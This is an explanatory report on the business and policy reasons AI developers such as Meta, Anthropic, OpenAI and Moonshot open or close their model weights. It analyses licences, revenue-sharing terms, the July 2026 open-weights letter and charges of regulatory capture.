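The table shows whether each of five explanations would have led an observer to expect what Meta did.

| Explanation | Opened Llama, 2023–24 | Closed Muse Spark, April 2026 | Opened Glimmer and Spark 1.2, August–October 2026 | Closed Muse Wonder, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders improve technology that Meta uses | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Free models reduce rivals' sales | Yes | No | Yes | No |
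| Meta opens models when it is behind | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta keeps what it hopes to sell | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Openness helps Meta's lobbying | Partly | No | Yes | No |

Better AI is valuable to Meta's advertising business, which brought in $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Meta (2026) told investors in July that AI was improving results for advertisers and speeding up every major part of its core business. But Meta gets these benefits by using its models, whether or not anyone else can download them. Publishing the weights helps the advertising business only if outsiders improve the models or make them cheaper to run.

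A small improvement would be enough, because if outsiders' work raised advertising revenue by 0.1%, Meta would earn about $240 million more a year at the second-quarter rate. Meta made such work easier in October by supporting chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and by helping developers train the model further with PyTorch, a programming framework that Meta created and gave away years ago. Supporting several chip makers may also help Meta as a buyer, since it spent $31 billion on data centres and other capital goods in the second quarter. Yet the same benefits were available in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed.

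A wish to hurt OpenAI and Anthropic explains even less of the timing. The better a free model is, the more pressure it puts on the price of closed ones, so a company set on hurting its rivals would have given away Muse Spark as soon as it narrowed the gap, and Muse Wonder after that. Instead, Meta waited six months and gave away an older version. Meta may welcome lower sales for its competitors, but it does not seem to have timed its releases to do the most damage.

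Weak performance explains some of Meta's changes of course. A runner-up loses little by giving its model away, and Nolan suggests that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But Muse Spark was also behind in April, and Meta kept it closed. Meta had published Llama 3 even though it matched or beat closed models on several tests. The commentator M.G. Siegler thinks Meta abandoned openness in 2025 because the closed approach seemed to have won, which would mean Meta copied the leaders' strategy before it had caught up with their models.

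The hope of selling access best fits Meta's change of course. In 2024, Meta had no such sales to lose. Over the following year or so, it began to favour models that it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. It also had growing reason to look for new income, as its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, fell from $8.55 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $784 million a year later, according to PPC Land. Li said in July 2025 that Meta was not thinking about external uses for its computing capacity, but by July 2026 it was selling outside developers access to its models.

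Zuckerberg's view of a technical lead changed accordingly. In 2024 he argued that competitors were so close that Meta lost little by releasing a model. In 2026 he again wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, but concluded that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Both conclusions can be right, because a short lead is worth much more to a company that charges for access. The lead is worth little once a better model is on sale, which fits the release of Muse Spark 1.2 three days after Muse Wonder.

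One weakness of this explanation is that Meta closed Muse Spark in April 2026, three months before it opened the API to outside developers. Meta may have been preparing to sell access, or trying to catch up without showing competitors its methods. Safety could also explain why Meta keeps its strongest models closed and releases older ones. We can't tell safety from commercial motives by the order of releases, since both are reasons to open the weaker model first.

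Lobbying helps explain why Meta announced its return to openness in August. It had signed the July letter on open weights, and on July 28 Zuckerberg published an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal*, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). In the August essay, Meta asked Washington to ease restrictions on training data, leave foreign open models alone and protect distillation, on the grounds that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Releasing a strong American open model made these requests more credible. The requests also serve Meta's interest as an application company, because distillation and foreign competition both make models cheaper. But Meta made the same case while keeping its best models closed.

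The economics of complements therefore predicts that Meta would release Llama and later return to open weights. It does not on its own predict that Meta would make Muse Spark and Muse Wonder closed models, which also depends on the income Meta hopes to earn from models. Meta now treats its newest models much as Anthropic would, and treats its older ones like an application company that has no model sales to protect.

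### Companies that build on other people's models

Most application companies never face this choice because they don't train frontier models. Palantir sells software that lets governments and businesses combine their data and use AI to act on it. It offers customers models from several developers and also signed the July letter. In early 2025 its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that the commoditization of language models, which Palantir had long expected, was now a fact. Commoditization helps Palantir because customers who pay less for models can spend more on software that connects those models to their data.

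ServiceNow, whose software handles tasks such as employees' requests for technical help, adapts free models and publishes the results. It built Apriel-1.5, a 15-billion-parameter model, on an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral. Cursor, which makes programming software, based Composer 2, launched in March 2026, on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. By starting from a finished model, these companies avoid most of the cost of training one and can concentrate on the tasks their customers need. Cursor can also keep money it would otherwise pay Anthropic or OpenAI.

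Much of the public evidence on savings comes from companies that want customers to switch. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg said that running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as using closed models such as GPT-4o. Nvidia's figure of up to ten times lower costs came from companies that host open models. Airbnb had less to gain from the comparison. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that it relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap, but he did not publish a before-and-after comparison of Airbnb's bills. Open-weight models rose to almost 31% of tokens on Databricks' gateway, which shows that many businesses use them but does not measure their savings.

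Amazon's test results for Ergo allow a rough estimate of the savings in programming. If a coding tool tries Ergo first and sends only the failures to Claude Opus 5.5, its maker pays $1.41 for every task and another $14.10 for each of the 34.6% that Ergo fails, or about $6.29 per task on average. That is 55% less than using Opus for everything.

The estimate assumes that the tool can recognise a failure at no cost. Programmers can often do this by running automated tests, but a wrong answer to a legal question may go unnoticed until it has done harm. The tool may also send Opus the hardest tasks, which probably cost more than average. Switching also takes work. At this rate, a company that spends $5,000 a month on models would save about $33,000 a year, which probably wouldn't pay for an engineer to test and maintain the new system. A company that spends $500,000 a month, however, would save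 $3.3 million a year.

Application companies can benefit from free models even if they never switch to one, because a seller that knows they could leave has less room to raise its price. Large customers may be able to negotiate a discount, and smaller ones benefit if competition from free models lowers the list price.

Application companies still depend on somebody to pay for the next free model. A company that built on Llama could keep running it after Meta changed course, but it had to wait 16 months after Llama 4 for Meta to publish a successor. In the meantime, Cursor and Airbnb turned to Chinese models, which is one reason restrictions on those models could hurt American application companies.

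## Companies whose product is the model itself

A free model eliminated the model seller's profit in the example with two monopolists, and it could similarly hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell little else. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Mistral and a few other developers depend on their models just as much, yet they publish the weights. Somebody still has to pay for training, and some of these developers have begun charging the companies that host their free models.

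### What Anthropic wants

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline to sign the July letter on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business.

Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them.

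His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

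Amodei's second concern is that people may use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks these risks may be greater for open-weight models, because developers can hardly monitor how people use them or keep safeguards in place, and cannot withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

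Amodei proposes three measures instead. The first is for the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. The second is for it to act against "industrial-scale" distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. The third is to require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks the testing would have to be global to work, and he considers Chinese cooperation possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

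Amodei agrees with much of the letter. He accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". But he rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions before release.

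The statement does not specify how capable a model must be to need testing, or what happens if a model fails. If a failed test blocks release, Amodei's third measure could keep the most capable open models off the market one at a time, even without a ban on open models as a category.

### OpenAI's warnings and its signature

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, under a licence that lets any company use them commercially. The larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models at the time. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was much stronger, and kept its weights private. Releasing the open models therefore cost OpenAI little revenue, and it gave customers who wanted to run a model on their own machines an alternative to Chinese models.

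OpenAI joined Anthropic in warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, and objected to distillation in particular, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. A spokesperson said OpenAI saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI did not explain how such a framework would treat weights that anyone can download.

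OpenAI then signed the July letter, a day or two after its first signers published it. On July 23, the day before the letter was published, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspects that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had just been required to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. A few weeks before that, the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns.

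OpenAI's signature commits it to nothing and is compatible with the warnings, because the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions and accepts that unlawful copying of closed models is a problem. OpenAI has differed more clearly from Anthropic on state law. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general seek penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision.

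### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its leading companies bend regulation to their own benefit. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

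In March 2026, Sacks described the mechanism in more detail, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). He said Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or to sell chips anywhere in the world. He acknowledged that the motive might be ideological rather than a wish to keep out competitors. By August he was calling the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues for approval, which Chinese developers would not face.

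Amodei replied that the effect depends on what the rules contain (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also argued that open weights only partly prevent the concentration of power, because people still need compute to run them.

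A ban on Chinese open models would probably have helped Anthropic more than any of the three measures Amodei supports, because it would have removed some of the closest cheap substitutes for Claude from the American market. His opposition to a ban counts against the crudest version of the charge, but the three measures could also raise competitors' costs.

Chip controls do so deliberately. Chinese developers pay more for compute or go without, and the controls work only to the extent that this makes their models worse. American start-ups bear little of the cost. While chips are scarce, these start-ups might even get them more easily if Nvidia sells fewer to China. Nvidia has the most to lose of any American company, and it does not compete with Claude in any important way.

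Action against distillation protects model sellers more directly, because companies that can no longer train on a competitor's answers have to do more of the research themselves. American officials have accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to help create Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. According to Axios, advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft could restrict even models that companies developed independently. Amodei limits his proposal to industrial-scale operations, so it might not affect a start-up that trains on a few thousand answers, but he does not say where the line is. Critics also think Anthropic is badly placed to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

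The direct cost of mandatory testing would burden small developers more. If the tests cost $5 million per model, Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend less than 0.01% of a year's revenue on each model. Moonshot would spend 1.7%, since its revenue was running at $300 million a year in June, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). An exemption based on revenue would spare Moonshot, but the July statement bases the threshold on capability, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 would almost certainly be above it.

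Failing the test could harm a developer far more than the expense of taking it. The developer of a closed model that helps with dangerous biology can filter requests, monitor users and retake the test. The developer of an open model has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so it may be able to pass only by making the model less capable. The same test would therefore stop more open models than closed ones. That is the test's purpose if open weights really are more dangerous, but otherwise it mainly protects Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that may make open weights safer, which would narrow the difference.

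Kahn thinks the charge of regulatory capture is weak. San Francisco's restaurants comply with many rules, which big chains probably find easier than family businesses do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with food safety rules. Seeking capture would also be risky for Anthropic, because a regulator that could hold back models could hold back Claude. The government had already kept Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks that summer. None of this reveals Anthropic's motives, but it does suggest that the details that matter most to competitors are the definition of illegitimate distillation, the threshold for testing and the consequences of a failed test.

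### Who pays for the independent open models

Moonshot, founded in Beijing in 2023, is the independent developer whose finances are easiest to follow. It sells subscriptions to its Kimi apps and access for programmers. According to Sacra, it also charges other companies for engineers to install its models. Its annualized revenue rose from $100 million in early March 2026 to $300 million in June.

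Investors provide much more. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the state-controlled China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent had invested earlier. By September, Moonshot had filed confidentially for a stock market listing and was raising money at a valuation of $50 billion, almost 170 times its annual revenue rate in June. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, about 20 times its annual revenue rate.

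DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early research. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion from investors at a valuation of $74 billion. That valuation depends on what DeepSeek might earn later, since its revenue in the first seven months of the year was about 475 million yuan, or $71 million (LatePost, *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*).

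The annual revenue rates that Chinese developers announce can be ambiguous. LatePost points out that ARR can mean either recurring subscription income or recent revenue projected over a full year, and that some companies don't say which they mean. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reported first-half revenue of 954 million yuan, about $142 million, and then an ARR of $1.6 billion in August. If the second figure projects one month's revenue over a year, Zhipu took in almost as much in that month as in the entire first half.

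Mistral sells a chat assistant, access to its models, and custom installations for businesses and governments. Its investors include the French state bank Bpifrance and the chip-equipment maker ASML, which led a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. Mistral also charges for some of the weights it publishes. According to IntuitionLabs, one of its licences requires a separate agreement for any commercial use, regardless of the customer's size.

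The American developers have shorter track records. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models, and hopes to earn money from large companies and governments that build on them. Arcee AI is much smaller, and sells hosting and customised models to businesses. Tom's Hardware notes that both were already publishing weights when they signed the July letter, as was Mistral. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells Tinker, a service that lets customers train open-weight models for their own tasks without managing chips. Interconnects calls it the most popular service of its kind. Tinker complements free models, so Thinking Machines can profit from other companies' published weights as well as its own.

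Nvidia, which gains from cheap models, has invested in Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines. It thereby pays part of the costs of developers that have no large complementary business. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot has a similar effect, though Alibaba also competes with Moonshot through Qwen. If chip and cloud companies stopped investing, these developers would need to earn much more from their models.

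### Why hosts can charge less

Suppose a developer charges 12 cents for a request, of which 8 cents pays for machine time. The other 4 cents has to cover training, research and salaries. A host that downloads the weights has no training costs, so it can charge 9 cents and still make a profit. If the developer matches that price, it keeps only 1 cent.

Large cloud companies can charge even less because they pay less for machines and can earn money on other services. BestHub reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sold coding subscriptions based on open models at prices far below those of developers that hoped to earn money from paid access.

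Hosts have built large businesses this way. Together AI and Fireworks AI had each passed $1 billion in annual revenue by August 2026, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). Both companies spend much of that revenue on machine time and host many developers' models, so it does not measure how much Moonshot or DeepSeek lost to them. But weak demand is clearly not the developers' main problem. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* found that open-weight models' share of tokens on one gateway run by the software company Vercel rose from 28% in late June 2026 to a peak of 62% in August.

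Moonshot's original Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to release later ones openly, according to the technology blog Interconnected. An unknown developer gives up little by opening its model, and the publicity can bring customers and investors.

A shortage of compute gives Chinese developers another reason to publish their models' weights. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers to keep capacity for existing ones. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* says that publishing the weights lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have built. Customers whom Moonshot cannot serve can still use Kimi through those companies, but until July 2026 Moonshot had no right to any of the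 money they paid.

### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web page programming, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), though Artificial Analysis judged its overall performance closer to that of the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

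The weights of Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* take up 1.56 terabytes, too much for the eight-chip server that can hold Amazon's Ergo. Few customers will want to run such a large model themselves, so most of the money is in hosting, and Moonshot AI's licence deals mainly with that use.

Anyone may use, modify and redistribute K3 free of charge, subject to two main conditions. The first concerns "Model as a Service", which means giving others access to the model with control over its inputs, settings or training data. If a company that does this and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. Amazon set the same limit for Ergo in December. Interconnected remarks that almost every cloud platform that resells models has to negotiate at that level.

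The second condition requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently, including products based on modified versions. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that earlier Kimi licences contained a similar rule, but that the condition for hosts was new.

The hosting condition does not apply to several kinds of user. A bank that runs K3 for its own staff pays nothing, whatever its revenue. A coding tool that uses K3 only inside particular features does not count as a model service, and neither does a marketplace that only passes requests to another host. Customers of Moonshot or its certified partners are exempt from both conditions.

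The licence does not set a price. Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported in August that Moonshot was asking the three American cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, but Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller platforms. In the example above, a host that charges 12 cents and owes 30% pays the developer 3.6 cents and keeps 0.4 cents after paying for machine time. It would lose money at any price below about 11.4 cents, so it can no longer undercut the developer by much.

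The arrangement also helps a developer that is short of chips. Suppose its machines can handle 1 million requests a day, but customers want 4 million. With a closed model, it earns $40,000 a day after paying for machine time. If hosts serve the other 3 million requests and pay the 30% share, it earns another $108,000 a day without buying more chips.

Early prices fit this explanation. When the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. But first-day prices may also reflect a shortage of machines large enough to run the model, and it is not public which of the seven had agreed to share revenue.

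A revenue share partly undoes the effect of a free model for customers, because the host's price then includes the developer's margin. A company that can run K3 itself still avoids paying that margin, but most customers cannot run the model themselves.

Collecting the money may be difficult. Hosts would owe Moonshot a share based on how many tokens their customers use, and The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the hosts would count the tokens that determine their own bills. If Moonshot demanded access to the records to check the count, customers might worry about what a Chinese company could see.

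The contract makes Moonshot's openness more profitable, but it also gives the American government more power to restrict the model. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit downloading weights alone, because they might treat it as an exempt transfer of information. A revenue-sharing contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which the Commerce Department might block or sanctions might forbid. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already suggested putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

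Interconnects describes such licences as experiments in funding open models close to the frontier. Alibaba was seeking similar agreements with large users of its new open model, according to Reuters, even though it can also host the model on its own cloud.

### Are Chinese developers keeping their best models?

If these licences don't bring in enough money, a developer can sell a closed model instead, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Interconnects has described the independent Chinese developers' funding as precarious and identified a conflict between releasing their strongest models and focusing on products that earn money now.

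Moonshot has so far delayed publishing its weights but still published them. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, as a paid service at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The programmer's request in the Cursor example would cost 12 cents, half as much as with Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis rated K3.1 Pro above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and below Opus 5.5, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thought no model with open or promised weights had come so close to the frontier. Moonshot therefore had reason to keep the model closed, but by November 5 it had put the weights on Hugging Face (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*).

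The delay was less than two weeks for both K3 and K3.1 Pro. That is long enough to sell early access while public interest is greatest, but too short to stop customers from waiting for a cheaper host.

Moonshot kept one stronger version to itself. It says it removed material about cyberattacks from the public model's training data to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Even after the cuts, the model Moonshot gave away was more than twice as successful as K3, which it had published in July and which solved 33.3%.

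## Does a company's revenue predict its stance on open weights?

The popular rule of thumb that a company's revenue predicts its stance on open weights doesn't easily fit Moonshot or Google. Moonshot earns its money from its models but publishes their weights, while Google earns most of its money from advertising but keeps its best models closed. Axios stated the rule cautiously in July 2026, writing that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open-weight AI. The newsletter A Letter a Day goes further, describing Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers as using variations of one strategy, in which a company protects its own layer of the AI industry by funding openness in another.

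The models a company publishes are better evidence of its interests than the letters it signs, because publishing a model that customers would have paid for can cost it a lot of revenue, while signing a letter is free.

### Who signed the July letter

The 25 original signers of Nvidia's letter fall into six groups by main business.

| Main business | Original signers |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and cloud computing | Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia |
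| Software and other products that use AI | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Meta, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Models with published weights | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection |
| Sites for sharing or comparing models | Arena, Hugging Face |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Non-profits and lobby groups | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla |

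The 13 companies in the top two rows gain when models get cheaper, as the economics of complements predicts. James (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta is a borderline case because it had begun selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 earlier that month, but Fortune reported that this model trailed the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard.

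OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, sold closed frontier models, and all four were missing on July 24. Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain the most from a crackdown on open models. Revenue therefore correctly predicted what all four companies did that day.

A few days later, the prediction was right only about Anthropic. PPC Land counted 77 signers, including Google, SpaceX and OpenAI. TechRadar reported that OpenAI had added its name quietly. None of these companies had changed its business over the weekend, but reporters had begun to name the companies that hadn't signed, which probably made refusing more embarrassing than signing.

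*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signers of Nvidia's letter on August 2, by then including Amazon, and the letter had more than 270 a day later. Apple, Oracle, Qualcomm and Salesforce had not signed, although they sell devices, cloud computing, chips and business software, and so should all want cheap models. Their absence is weak evidence of how they act in practice. Salesforce, for example, owned 48 public code repositories for research papers on language models by Habibi's count, more than IBM (36), Amazon (30) or Nvidia (18), which all signed.

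### Predictions and outcomes for twelve companies

The simplest version of the economics of complements predicts that a company that mainly sells access to its own models will neither support open weights nor publish a strong model. It predicts that every other company will support open weights and publish any models it makes. The last column of the table shows whether each company's statements and releases fit this prediction.

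| Company | Main revenue | Prediction | What it said | What it released | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Open | Helped write the letter | Nemotron models, with data | Yes |
| AMD | Chips | Open | Signed later | Small Instella models, with data | Yes |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud | Open | Signed later | Ergo, with limits on large hosts | Yes |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud | Open | Signed at once | Seven new models, all closed | In words only |
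| Google | Advertising | Open | Signed within days | Small Gemma models; Gemini closed | In words only |
| Meta | Advertising | Open | Signed at once | Llama and older Muse models; newest closed | In words, partly in conduct |
| ServiceNow | Business software | Open | Signed at once | Apriel, based on a Mistral model | Yes |
| Alibaba | Retail and cloud | Open | Did not sign | Most Qwen models; Qwen3-Max closed | Mostly, in conduct |
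| OpenAI | Own models | Closed | Signed within days | gpt-oss; best models closed | In conduct only |
| Anthropic | Own models | Closed | Declined to sign | Claude closed | Yes |
| Mistral | Own models | Closed | Signed at once | Many models, some with licence limits | No |
| Moonshot | Own models | Closed | Did not sign | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | No, in conduct |

Alibaba and Moonshot had little reason to sign a letter about American leadership, so the letter can only test whether revenue predicts the public stance of the other ten companies. The revenue-based prediction is right about eight of them, but guessing that all ten would sign would have been right about nine. Signing also commits a company to little. Willison writes that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter, yet four months later Microsoft presented seven models without publishing the weights of any.

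The prediction does worse on what companies actually do, where it is right about seven of the 12 and partly right about Meta. A rule that ignores revenue does better. Under this rule, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models, keep them closed, and every other company publishes its weights. The rule is right about ten companies, partly right about Meta and wrong only about Microsoft.

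It is easy to find a rule that fits cases whose outcomes are already known, so Habibi's larger sample of 86 language models is useful here. In that sample, a model's lead over the best open model of its time accounts for 31% of the variation in whether its developer opened it. Adding whether the developer was a for-profit company and whether it was Google, Meta or Microsoft raises this to 37%, so the type of company adds little. Other things being equal, the three giants opened their models about as often as non-profits did. But a lead of 21 points on a 100-point test was enough to cancel out the difference between a giant and an ordinary company.

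Being one of three giants is only a rough measure of how much a company earns from complements, and the sample ends before most of the releases in the table. The importance of a lead does not refute the economics of complements, because the earlier condition for when releasing a model is profitable includes L, the profit given up on the model. The evidence counts against predictions based on revenue alone.

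### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google is active in all four layers, so it already has the benefit that a free model would give a company selling only compute. In the example with two monopolists, suppose that one company owned both the model and the compute. It would charge $50 for the pair and earn $2,500, exactly what the compute seller earns when somebody else's model is free, so publishing the model would add nothing. In reality, publishing Gemini would cost Google money, because Amazon and Microsoft could then sell it too. A free Gemini would also hurt Anthropic, which Google has invested in and which is one of its largest cloud customers.

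Xu and colleagues analyse a merger between a developer and the company that adapts its model. The merged company drops the fee between them and chooses full openness. Openness is safe for it because the analysis assumes that its own application will never switch to a rival's model. Google would still lose sales to competing clouds if it opened its model. Where competitors could resell a model, owning complements is a reason to publish it mainly when the company lacks a strong model of its own or can't sell one profitably.

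This explanation is incomplete, because two companies with similar businesses can choose differently. Alibaba works in most of the same layers as Google, yet it publishes large Qwen models that competing clouds can host. Alibaba also has a weaker position at the frontier and operates under American export controls, and the comparison doesn't reveal which difference matters.

OpenAI's signature contradicts the prediction more than its releases do. Early in 2025, after DeepSeek's success, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added, in a remark quoted by Willison, that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy was not its highest priority. OpenAI kept its best models closed even after releasing gpt-oss.

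OpenAI may also lose less from other companies' free models than the example with two monopolists suggests. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the use of both open and closed models grew, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), and many users kept paying for closed models that cost several times as much as open ones. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money, according to figures from the non-profit Mozilla published by Tech Policy Press, so closed models earn roughly 12 times as much for the same amount of work. Part of that gap must exist because closed models do harder tasks. As long as the gap lasts, a company like OpenAI can support existing open models and still have a strong reason not to publish its own best one.

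Advertising was Meta's main source of revenue throughout, so it cannot explain why Meta changed course twice. The income Meta hoped to earn from selling access explains why it closed some models, but not why it changed back in August 2026. A month after it began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, Meta promised to publish version 1.2, even though it had more sales to lose than in April.

The competition from open models had changed, however. Habibi measures a model's lead over the best open model, not its distance from the best model overall. In April, Muse Spark may well have been ahead of every open model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, and Meta announced its return to open weights two weeks later. Even in October, Meta described Muse Spark Open as the most capable "US" open-weight model, which suggests that a Chinese one was better and that Meta gave up little by publishing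 its own. The change in competition would explain Meta's second change of course, but only if Muse Spark was ahead of the open models in April.

### Catching up

A company that trails the leaders may publish its models to win attention, developers and outside help, whatever else it sells. This explains Mistral and Moonshot, which have no large chip or cloud business. It also fits OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-2 but keep GPT-3 closed, which Habibi notes was far ahead of its open counterparts. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) similarly treats Meta's return to openness as an attempt to revive a struggling strategy.

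Moonshot gave away Kimi K3.1 Pro even though customers would have paid for it. Its wish to catch up with Anthropic explains that decision better than the profit it could have earned by keeping the model closed. Microsoft is the main exception to the pattern of trailing companies releasing open models, since it trails its partners but keeps its models closed. Catching up also doesn't explain why Nvidia spends far more on open models than AMD does. Neither is a leading model developer, but Nvidia has a much larger share of the profits from chips.

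In their formula, Jamison and Yu assume a "frontier proximity penalty", a cost of openness that rises steeply as a model approaches the best one available. Because the penalty is an assumption, it isn't evidence that leaders close their models. All 95 models in their sample are open, so the data can't show why a company keeps a model closed.

### Beliefs about safety and power

Business interest alone doesn't predict the position of either Mozilla or Anthropic. Mozilla is among the signers with no obvious financial stake in cheap models. It says it signed because it believes openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, though it doesn't always agree with the other signers. On the other side, Anthropic opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though the ban would have reduced competition for Claude.

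However, companies whose leaders share fears about AI don't always take the same position on open weights. On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among its 1,324 signers. Only one of the two companies had signed the letter on open weights, though that letter is about different risks.

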